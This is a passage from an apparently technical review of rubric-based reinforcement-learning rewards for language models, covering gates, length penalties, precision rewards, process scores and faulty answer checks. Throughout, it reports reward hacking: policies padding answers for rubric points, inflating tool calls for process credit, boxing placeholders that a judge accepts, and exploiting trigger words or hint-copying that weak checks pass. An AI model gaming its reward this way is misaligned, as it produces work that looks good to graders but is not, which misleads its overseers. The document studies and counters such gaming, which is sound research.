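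Wrong answers in the group shrink the effect. If two wrong answers with gated rewards of 0 join the pair, the four advantages become +0.98, +1.02, −1.00 and −1.00. The longer right answer now leads the shorter one by 0.04 instead of 2. The pressure to pad is strongest on questions the policy almost always gets right. If it answers a question correctly half the time, all eight answers will be right in only 0.4% of groups. At 90% accuracy the figure is 43%, and at 98% it is 85%. In a gated run, the policy could show little padding early on and start to pad once accuracy is high.

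Two simple changes to the algorithm would weaken this pressure. The first is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The two right answers then have advantages of −0.01 and +0.01, so the rubric counts for no more than its stated share, but the updates still all push in the same direction and can add up over a long run. The second is to skip groups in which every answer is right, which removes the pressure from those groups but also stops the rubric from improving their explanations.

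Measuring how much padding a gate leaves requires tracking answer length during gated training separately for right and wrong answers, because an average over all answers can mislead. Suppose right answers start at 400 tokens and wrong ones at 1,000, with half the answers right, so the average is 700. If accuracy then rises to 80% and right answers grow to 500 tokens while wrong ones stay at 1,000, the average falls to 600 even though right answers have become 25% longer. The six experiments below show how rubric-trained policies respond to other remedies, some of which could work alongside a gate. None of them combines a rubric with a gate on the final answer, so none provides this measurement.

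### Charging for length

The closest test comes from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that accepts sound, to reason about recordings and then choose an answer from a list. Their reward is

$$R = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f + 0.5\,s + 0.15\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{256}\right)$$

where a is the answer check, f is 1 if the output has the required format, s is the rubric score for the reasoning, and ℓ is the length of the reasoning in tokens. This is an additive reward, not a gate, but the answer check outweighs the rubric, so right answers nearly always rank above wrong ones.

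The rubric changes during training. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the eight answers in a group and writes up to three new criteria. The training code drops every criterion on which all eight answers get the same verdict and keeps at most five of the rest. The table shows the changes in length and in accuracy on three audio benchmarks.

| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
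|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check and format | Shrinks almost to nothing | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| With the evolving rubric | Grows without settling | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| With the rubric and length penalty | Stays stable | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

Even with a heavily weighted answer check, the rubric made the reasoning grow until its length became unstable. The evolving criteria probably made this worse, because there were always new ones to meet. The experiment can't show whether the growth came from right or wrong answers, since an additive reward gives rubric points to both.

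The penalty stopped the growth without lowering accuracy. It is less certain that the penalty improved accuracy, because the gains over the unpenalized rubric were only about 8 questions out of 1,000, 12 out of 1,000 and 32 out of 5,000, and Yu and colleagues chose the penalty weight of 0.15 using results on the same three benchmarks. At a weight of 0.20, accuracy fell to 77.2, 64.4 and 64.7, which is no better overall than with no penalty.

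The penalty in effect subtracts 0.15/256, or about 0.0006, from the reward for each token. If a rubric has five criteria of equal weight, meeting one more adds 0.1 to the reward, which offsets the penalty on about 171 tokens. Rambling therefore no longer raises the reward, but a 25-token sentence still does if it meets another criterion. This matters for rubrics like the medical ones, where the easiest points often take only a sentence.

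A badly placed penalty can do damage. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents. They first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the share of rubric criteria met as the reward. Their test, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Lengths in the table are medians in tokens.

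| Training | Tasks solved | Reasoning length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Then rubric reward | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Then rubric reward with length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The plain rubric reward made answers 72% longer and solved 1.8 percentage points more tasks. The policy also failed slightly more often on criteria that forbid invented content. Wu and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added a penalty that starts when the reasoning reaches 8,000 tokens and grows until it cancels the reward at 16,000. With the penalty, answers were about a third shorter than under the plain reward, but the policy solved fewer tasks than it had before reinforcement learning.

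The penalty seems to have targeted the wrong text. It penalized reasoning, which a model needs to work through a long document, while the padding that earns rubric points is in the answer. The median reasoning length ended up at half the level where the penalty starts, so the policy shortened its reasoning far more than it had to. Penalizing only the answer's length would better test whether answers can be shortened without reducing accuracy.

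### Charging relative to the group

A fixed limit also treats easy and hard questions alike. Li, Lou and colleagues, whose case for multiplying a brevity score by task success came up earlier, compare each answer with the others in its group instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward by

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the group's average. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. To choose the value 0.33, they looked for the strongest penalty under which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost never fall below its group's average reward.

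The table compares this method with plain GRPO. The first three rows use a 7B reasoning model with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics and code. The last two use an 8B chat model scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each cell gives the score, followed by the average length in tokens.

| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | With the length factor |
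|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

This is the best evidence that a policy can write less without losing accuracy. The only drop is 0.8 points on programming, where a smaller model gained 1.5 points. The chat results are the most relevant to rubrics because a reward model, like a rubric, gives graded scores, and it tends to favor long answers. Plain GRPO doubled the length of the chat answers, but with the length factor their length barely changed and the scores still rose.

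Li, Lou and colleagues also tested a rule by Arora and Zanette on a 1.5B model. The rule penalizes length only in correct answers, by subtracting a small amount from their reward. On AIME, where the model is usually wrong, accuracy held up at about 41%. On the much easier MATH500, it fell from 87.2% under plain GRPO to 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and to 60.5% with a weight of 0.2. They attribute the drop to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easy problems. The example of the two right answers suggests why a weight as small as 0.01 could have this effect. On easy problems many groups are all correct, so a tiny length penalty can distort training just as a tiny rubric bonus can.

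Li, Lou and colleagues also discard any group in which every answer earns the top reward. If they kept these groups, the model could learn only brevity from them. With a rubric reward, this filter would rarely remove a group, because correct answers usually get different rubric scores.

They didn't try the method with a rubric, and its effect there would depend heavily on how the reward combines the rubric with the answer check. If the reward for the two right answers above is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the rubric score, the answer that scores 0.8 gets a lower reward than the one that scores 0.6 once it is 9% longer. That would stop padding, but it would also discourage most useful explanation. If the reward is simply the rubric score for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the answer that scores 0.8 can be up to 3.7 times as long and still get the higher reward. The factor of 0.33 would therefore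 need recalibrating for each reward formula.

### Changing what the rubric pays for

A length charge can't tell a padded sentence from a useful one. Other remedies leave length alone and try to make padding earn less.

Wu and colleagues tried one of these in the same experiment. They made half of the reward proportional to the share of criteria met and gave the other half only to answers that met every criterion. This resembles the grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, with the whole rubric as one group. With ten criteria, an answer that meets nine earns 0.45 and one that meets all ten earns 1, so the last criterion is worth 0.55 and each of the others 0.05.

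That increases the incentive to cover everything. Answers were 18% shorter than under the plain rubric reward, at a median of 2,116 tokens, but the reasoning grew by 37% to 14,398 tokens. The share of tasks solved fell back to 22.8%, its level before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues suggest that full passes were too rare to learn from. If the algorithm standardizes rewards as GRPO does, this can't be the whole reason, because a group with no full pass would have the same advantages as under the plain rubric reward. Judging errors may have contributed, since one wrong verdict on an otherwise perfect answer now lowers the reward by 0.55 instead of 0.1.

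*Eat Your Precision* tests a more obvious fix for rubrics that mostly reward including things, which is to give more weight to the criteria that penalize faults (absence-based criteria). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions from RubricHub and had a language model increase the weights of all absence-based criteria. They also tested adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be needed and one requiring every claim to be correct.

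Their own proposal changes the formula. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a judge marks which units help to meet each rubric item. Each item has one point of credit, which it shares equally among those units, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines it with the rubric score s:

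$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,s}{\beta^2 P + s}$$

With β = 1, the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score, and a larger β gives the rubric score more influence. Suppose a right answer has ten sentences, eight of which are needed and true, and a rubric score of 0.6. Its precision is 0.8 and its reward is 0.69. The policy then adds ten more sentences, which raise the rubric score to 0.8. If four of the new sentences are needed and true, precision falls to 0.6 and the reward stays at 0.69. The extra text raises the reward only if at least five of the new sentences are needed and true.

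GPT-5.4 assigned all the scores in the table. Coverage is the average rubric score, and the last column shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the answer over the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. Lengths are presumably in characters.

| Medical policy | Coverage | Precision | Length | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | |
| Plain rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
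| Absence-based criteria weighted up | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Precision reward, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Raising the weights shortened answers by 1% and slightly lowered precision. This makes sense because most padding isn't among the faults that a rubric lists. The general criteria describe padding, but an answer passes or fails each one as a whole. Once an answer has failed the criterion against unneeded parts, another unneeded sentence doesn't lower its score on that criterion any further. The precision reward falls with every such sentence, which is probably why it works so much better.

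The precision-trained policy cut length by 62% and lost 3.2 points of coverage. A version with β = 1.25 cut length by half and kept coverage at 35.8, as high as the plain rubric's. Coverage fell further on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, from 64.4 to 58.9. The preference figures may partly reflect the instructions GPT-5.4 followed, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues and favor short, accurate answers, but the policy also won 84.8% of comparisons under different instructions. None of these figures measures how often the final answer is right, so they show that the policy kept its coverage but not whether it kept its accuracy. The method also needs many more verdicts from the judge. In a check against stronger models, the judge was less reliable on which sentences were necessary (a correlation of 0.53) than on which were true (0.70).

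### Making a wrong guess cost something

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list of criteria but changes the marks. A response scores +1 for a criterion it covers correctly, 0 for one it omits and −1 for one it gets wrong. The usual yes-or-no marking gives 0 for both an omission and an error. A guess with probability q of being right therefore scores q on average under yes-or-no marking, but q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 under the new marks. Under the new marks, guessing raises the average score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

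This discourages confident errors but not padding in general. An unnecessary but correct remark still earns a full point, and an error about something outside the rubric lowers the score only slightly. Each rubric includes one general criterion on factual correctness, but it also gives a single verdict for the whole answer. A gate is still needed even with negative marks. In the bicarbonate example, taking 1.0 point from the thorough answer with the misplaced decimal lowers its score from 0.81 to 0.62, still far above the brief correct answer's 0.36.

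Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 mostly medical prompts with each kind of marking. The new marks raised its score on HealthBench-Hard from 32.7 to 36.4 and its average over six medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5. Five of the six are exam-style tests, and the changes on those ranged from −1.0 to +6.8 points, so there is no sign of a general loss of accuracy.

The evidence on length is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that their full method produced the shortest responses of all the variants, but they don't say by how much. Every variant also penalized very long responses, and the full method has another component. When all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs, once in each order, and training uses the preferences that are the same in both orders. The judge showed no length bias, since the longer and the shorter response each won 60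 of the 120 accepted comparisons. These comparisons are one way to learn from an all-correct group without rewarding more rubric items, although they apply only to exact ties.

These results all come from single training runs, and one of them suggests that runs vary a lot. The pairwise comparisons affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups (0.6%), yet the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 74.7 with them and 44.4 without. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point difference. If chance can move one benchmark that far, it could also explain the gain of about two points seen with negative marks.

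### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, dropping the same criteria for every answer in a group. This is meant to keep the policy from relying on any one criterion, such as a generic requirement for good organization that it can satisfy in every answer with the same opening summary.

Hiding criteria at random makes training reward padding less often, but it can't reverse the incentive, because each criterion an answer meets still raises its score on average. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, the shorter correct answer meets six, and the longer one meets those six and two more. If training hides five criteria, it hides both of the extra ones 22% of the time, and the two answers tie. In the other 78% of cases, the longer answer scores higher and gets an advantage of +1.

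The experiments are consistent with this. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria hidden | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA | Best ResearchQA score during training |
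|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

Hiding half the criteria added 7 points on ResearchQA late in training, but the policy still dropped 16.4 points from its best score by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when nothing was hidden. The method also reduced the share of criteria for which the training judge gave credit and the stronger judge didn't, from 37.3% to 29.5%. That makes it more useful against a policy that exploits its judge's mistakes than against one that pads correct answers, because the stronger judge also marks against a rubric and would give credit for a needless sentence that met a criterion.

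## What does a hard gate cost on difficult questions?

When every answer in a group is wrong, a hard gate gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens most of the time on the hardest questions and rarely on those the policy often solves. Researchers have tried to get a training signal from these all-wrong groups by making right answers more common or by giving wrong answers some credit for their reasoning. That credit has worked best when they limited it to all-wrong groups or to early training.

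### How often is every answer wrong?

Suppose the policy solves a question with probability p, its solve rate, and a group contains G independent rollouts. The chance that all of them are wrong is

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = (1-p)^G$$

| Solve rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 1% | about 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

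Larger groups help, but every extra rollout takes computing time, and at a 1% solve rate even 64 rollouts all fail about half the time. *DRIFT* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a plain answer check, where the model also learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right. It finds that at least 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers only if the solve rate is between about 18% and 82%. With a gated rubric the upper limit disappears, because answers in an all-right group can still have different rubric scores.

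The gate also removes the rubric's effect in many groups that contain a right answer. Under GRPO, if only one answer in a group is right, it gets the same advantage whatever its rubric score, so the rubric matters only when at least two answers are right. With eight rollouts, that happens in 63% of groups at a 25% solve rate, 6% at a 5% solve rate and 0.3% at 1%, so on hard questions a gated rubric is almost the same as a plain answer check.

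Real question sets contain many questions on which small models earn no reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that, before training, a 1.5B model earned no reward on 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 7B model earned none on 41.7%. On the harder DAPO-MATH, the figures were 82.9% and 79.2%. One pass of GRPO lowered each figure by less than six percentage points.

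A model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many groups will be all wrong. After training, the 1.5B model solved about 40% of a MATH test set. If every question had a solve rate of 40%, fewer than 2% of groups would be all wrong. The true share is far higher because the model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never.

A hard gate mainly wastes computation on difficult questions, as long as some groups contain a right answer. Verma trained a 32B model on hard competition mathematics, and the reward was exactly 0 on about 70% of steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and the model was learning from them. In another run, on a task the model could never do, the reward stayed at 0 for all 156 steps.

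### Should a nearly right answer earn something?

In the version of the bicarbonate example where all four answers are wrong, most people would give B, which misplaces a decimal, more credit than D, which muddles the formula. A hard gate gives both 0.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the general case for partial credit: a rubric can separate bad answers from partly right and nearly complete ones, whereas an answer check sorts answers into two levels at most. Early in training, when almost every answer is flawed, these distinctions give the policy something to learn from.

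The argument for the gate is that point-chasing exploits this credit. In this group, a plain rubric reinforces all of B, including the wrong dose and any unneeded explanation. It would reinforce just as strongly an answer that earned the same score from easy items, with no useful derivation. Tu and colleagues defend their gate on similar grounds.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for outputs that must satisfy two constraints. One gives half a point for each constraint met, and the other gives one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy could end up learning only the easy one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

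A rubric with a difficult final answer resembles the first case, because the rubric items are usually much easier to meet than the answer is to find. But the all-or-nothing reward can only work if the policy sometimes meets both constraints, and on the hardest questions it almost never does.

### Making right answers more common

Verma, who proposed the smooth gate, warns of a cold-start problem: if nearly every answer scores 0 for correctness, the gate blocks all the other rewards too, and training never gets started. Before gating, Verma recommends a warm start on worked solutions, partial credit in the answer score, and easier questions first. This advice comes from experience with other runs, and Verma doesn't report testing these remedies with the gate.

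A warm start is supervised training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. If it raises the solve rate from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one right answer rises from 8% to 34%. At a solve rate of 25%, that share is 90%.

Partial credit in the answer score depends only on the final answer, so extra explanation can't earn it. The overlap score in Verma's search agent kept the gate partly open for answers that were nearly right. Numerical answers are harder to grade this way. In the bicarbonate example, D's 40 mEq is closer to the correct 150 than B's 15, so a score for closeness would give the muddled formula more credit than the sound one. Verma warns that such a score can reward a wrong method that happens to produce a number close to the right one.

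Another option is to add a coarser question that the model can get right sooner. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistakes in records of other agents' work. For a record of a failed task, the main score is the share of correct steps that the model leaves alone multiplied by the share of mistakes that it catches. If no answer in the group catches a mistake, they all score 0 on this measure, so the researchers give it a weight of 0.7 and add 0.3 for correctly judging whether the task as a whole succeeded or failed. The extra term helps only when the answers disagree about that verdict. If they all get it right and none catches a mistake, they tie again at 0.3.

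The evidence for adding easier questions is more direct. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps all failed to get training started. Adding easier examples to the training set got it started without any change to the algorithm, and the model eventually solved the original task. This is one artificial task, but it suggests that partial credit may not be enough when the model never produces a right answer.

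### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO on the answer check when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, it switches to a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It ignores groups in which every answer is right. Unlike a hard gate, which acts on one answer at a time, VeriGate applies its rule to the whole group.

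In an all-wrong group, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer. VeriGate then standardizes these totals across every step in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in answer i, S_i is the number of steps in that answer, and c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of the totals.

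Suppose one wrong answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores after it gives totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The second answer's advantages are all negative, but the first answer's are +1.97, +0.45 and −0.90, so training reinforces its sound opening and discourages its faulty last step. This is close to what a teacher would want for answer B, which has a correct formula and a misplaced decimal.

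However, adding up later steps can give a longer answer a larger total if step scores are never negative. With three good steps scoring 0.9 each, the first step's total is 2.7, but with six mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each, it is 3.0. The method could therefore reward padding in all-wrong groups. The paper doesn't appear to report answer lengths for VeriGate that would show whether this happens.

The table shows the 1.5B model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects some of its biases, including the one from dividing by the standard deviation.

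| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One process score per answer, in every group | 10.0 |
| One process score per answer, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7 |
| Separate step scores, in every group | 21.7 |
| Separate step scores, in all-wrong groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Limiting the process score to all-wrong groups made the largest difference. It raised accuracy by 16.7 points when each answer had a single score and by 6.1 points when each step had its own. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding a weighted answer check to the step scores in every group. Increasing its weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

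The improvement over training without process scores is much smaller. VeriGate scores 3.0 points higher than GRPO and only 1.2 points higher than Dr. GRPO. With the 7B model, it scores 1.6 points higher than GRPO, partly because it solved one more of the 30 AIME problems. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so a few low-scoring tests dominate them.

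It is also unclear how much VeriGate helps with the hard questions themselves. Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on only the 2,969 MATH questions that still earned no reward after a pass of GRPO. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 24.7 on the six tests, compared with 14.9 for GRPO, but its solve rate on the training questions stayed close to zero. VeriGate seems to have left the model better at other questions than GRPO did. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, though, so VeriGate may have improved the model's ability or only reduced it less than GRPO did.

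The same experiment shows how a policy exploits process scores. The policy trained on one process score per answer received 0.51 from the model that supplied its rewards but only 0.03 from a different process reward model. VeriGate's scores were 0.20 and 0.14. Wrong answers with high process scores also tended to have more words and steps than other wrong answers, similar to the padding that rubrics encourage.

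Agrawal and colleagues didn't test replacing the step scores with a rubric. In an all-wrong group, a rubric would still favor thorough wrong answers like B, but it would have no influence in groups with a right answer.

### Shifting weight from the rubric to the answer

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, a separate project from Dr. SCI, change the weights as the policy improves. They train an 8B model to decide whether a scientific drawing meets its instructions, explain the decision and suggest corrections. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the reward is

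$$R = \alpha_t\,a + \beta_t\,s, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{\max}\,m_t^{\rho}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\max}\,(1-m_t)^{\rho}$$

Here, a is 1 if the decision is right, s is the share of rubric checkpoints that the reasoning covers, m_t is a moving average of recent accuracy, and ρ controls how sharply the weights change. The researchers call this a "soft relaxation" of gating. They also set α_max above β_max to keep the rubric from dominating.

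That condition isn't enough when accuracy is low. Suppose α_max is 1, β_max is 0.5 and ρ is 1. At 20% accuracy, a correct answer is worth 0.2 and full rubric coverage is worth 0.4, so a thorough wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. At 80% accuracy, the values are 0.8 and 0.1. With these settings, a correct answer is worth more than full rubric coverage only when accuracy is above one third.

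GRPO also limits what the schedule can do. As with a fixed weight, standardization cancels β_t in an all-wrong group, so the rubric has full influence there until β_t reaches exactly 0. The sampler in *SciGen-Verifier* may partly compensate, because it favors groups with a wide spread of rewards. As β_t falls, the spread in all-wrong groups narrows, so the sampler should choose fewer of them.

Supervised training alone gave 80.1% accuracy. Adding only the rubric stage raised it to 83.6%. Adding only the second stage, which rewards correct decisions, explanations and corrections, raised it to 82.7%. With both stages, accuracy was 86.3%. These results support training on a rubric before rewarding the full output, although the rubric stage had 15,000 questions and the second stage only 685. They don't show whether changing weights work better than fixed weights or a hard gate. The researchers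 found their formula "empirically more stable" but gave no figures for that comparison.

The policy also avoided a cold start, because supervised training had already given it 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no decision. The first stage used only questions that the policy got right between one and seven times in eight attempts. This filter avoids many all-wrong groups by removing the questions that cause them. A question with a 5% solve rate has only a 34% chance of passing.

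### Fading the process score to zero

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested a schedule that removes the process score completely. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and Fine Cut, a longer task that adds sound and transitions. The finished edit earns an outcome score from 0 to 1. A separate judge gives each turn +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for an error.

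The outcome and process scores are standardized separately, and then combined:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{process}}$$

Lowering λ therefore weakens the process score everywhere, unlike lowering β_t in *SciGen-Verifier*. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to 0 over the next ten, and used only the outcome score after that. The table gives results on 81 tasks, each attempted four times, from films that weren't in the training data.

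| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Faded process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the policy kept calling tools to gather evidence and often hit its turn or length limit before delivering an edit. After update 30, its process score continued to rise while its outcome score fell. This is another form of point-chasing, because each extra inspection could earn credit even if the policy didn't finish the task.

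Fading the process weight recovered the lost performance and gave the best overall score. Nearly all of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of task, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gains more because its attempts mix many good and bad turns, which a single outcome score can't distinguish. Twenty updates after the process weight reached 0, the policy still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only policy.

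Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers chose when to fade the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. The outcome score can also give partial credit to an imperfect edit. The experiment supports removing a process score before the policy learns to exploit it, but it doesn't compare fading with a hard gate.

### When to use a gate, a cap or a schedule

A hard gate is the better choice when the policy solves most of its training questions reasonably often and the rubric is easy to exploit. The gate wastes the computation spent on groups with no correct answer. With eight answers per group, that is about a tenth of groups at a solve rate of 25% and two thirds at 5%. Even at 5%, a warm start, easier questions or larger groups are worth trying before loosening the gate, because an ungated rubric can teach the policy to pad.

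A cap makes more sense when right answers stay rare and a program can verify intermediate results. Verma gives the example of an agent that fills in web forms, which should earn credit for fields that contain the correct values but not for clicking on fields. In the bicarbonate example, a wrong answer might earn capped credit for reaching 780 mEq as an intermediate result. General rubric items are a poor basis for this credit because a cap removes only part of their influence when every answer in a group is wrong. None of these experiments tested a cap, so the case for one rests on this reasoning.

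Gradually reducing the weight on the process score suits long tasks like Fine Cut, where it is hard to tell from the final result which of many actions helped. The time to start reducing it is when the process score keeps rising but the outcome score doesn't. Under ordinary GRPO, the weight has to reach 0. On the shorter editing tasks, outcome-only training did about as well and didn't need a judge for every turn.

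## What happens when the answer check is wrong, or the right answer rests on bad reasoning?

A hard gate makes the whole reward depend on the answer check, so mistakes in the check matter more. A wrong answer that the check accepts also earns its rubric points, and a right answer that it rejects gets no reward. Even an accurate check passes a right answer that the policy reached by luck, memory or faulty reasoning. A low rubric score can still reduce the reward for such an answer, but under GRPO the reduction has no effect when no other answer in the group passes.

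### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

In the bicarbonate example, the gate works because the check rejects answer B's 15 mEq. If the check missed the slipped decimal, B would get its full rubric score of 0.81, A would get 0.36, and the other two would get nothing. B's advantage would be +1.56 and A's +0.20, so training would favor the thorough wrong answer almost as strongly as it would without a gate.

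False acceptances do the most damage on hard questions. Suppose the policy solves a question 1% of the time and the check accepts 5% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are right and about 50 wrong ones pass, so five of every six accepted answers are wrong.

The error rate isn't the only thing that matters, though. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks. If a check accepts wrong answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at random with probability ρ⁻, the expected gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

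$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In theory, the policy still learns as long as J is above 0, only more slowly. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. Some models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

A policy can learn to cause errors in the answer check if they depend on what it writes rather than occurring at random. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, altered a check so that it accepted wrong answers when the response contained "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered check. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

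### A judge that accepted empty answers

Chen and colleagues saw a model judge accept a placeholder as a correct answer. Their prompt asked the policy to end with a boxed "ANSWER", meaning its own answer, but some responses ended with the literal word "ANSWER". For one such response, to a question about how animals perceive the world, the judge's written analysis presented the reference answer word for word as the policy's answer and then marked it correct. In an early run on 100,000 questions, the policy soon wrote almost nothing but placeholders and collapsed before completing one pass through the questions.

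Chen and colleagues then told the judge to reject placeholders, but the model-judged baseline in their published comparison still collapsed. They describe the baseline's average reward as high, and its standard deviation was 0.124. For a yes-or-no reward, this means the judge must have been accepting about 98% of answers.

In one of Chen and colleagues' later examples, the question is what a low hemoglobin level might indicate. The reference answer lists anemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and hemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells). The judge passed a response that named iron deficiency anemia, vitamin deficiencies and bone marrow disorders, although Chen and colleagues count only one of the four reference conditions as covered. The response is medically reasonable, but the judge's instructions required every key point to be present.

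The answer term in the successful reward uses the same instructions, but exploiting it adds at most 0.27 to the reward on the archosaur question. Giving the answer more weight would make the reward more like the one that collapsed.

A hard gate would give some protection against responses that contain only a placeholder. Under the product, such a response to the archosaur question would earn only about 0.25, for the pitfalls it avoids. But a policy could still earn the full reward without committing to an answer if it wrote a thorough explanation and boxed a placeholder.

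### A rule that checked too little

Rule-based checks can fail in a similar way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on automatic checks.) The answer has 12 digits, but the check covers only the last two. Every prompt includes a wrong answer as a hint, but its last two digits are correct, so copying it passes the check.

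Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the very small model Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers the check would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, using 320 responses in all. On test prompts, the share of answers the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed this pattern. Because they had already taught the model to copy hints, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such failures occur in ordinary training, but it shows how quickly one can become dominant once the model has learned the behavior.

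The check rewarded right answers and copied hints equally, so the fall in correctness needs explaining. If p is the share of answers that the check accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

$$\text{correctness} = p\,(1 - q)$$

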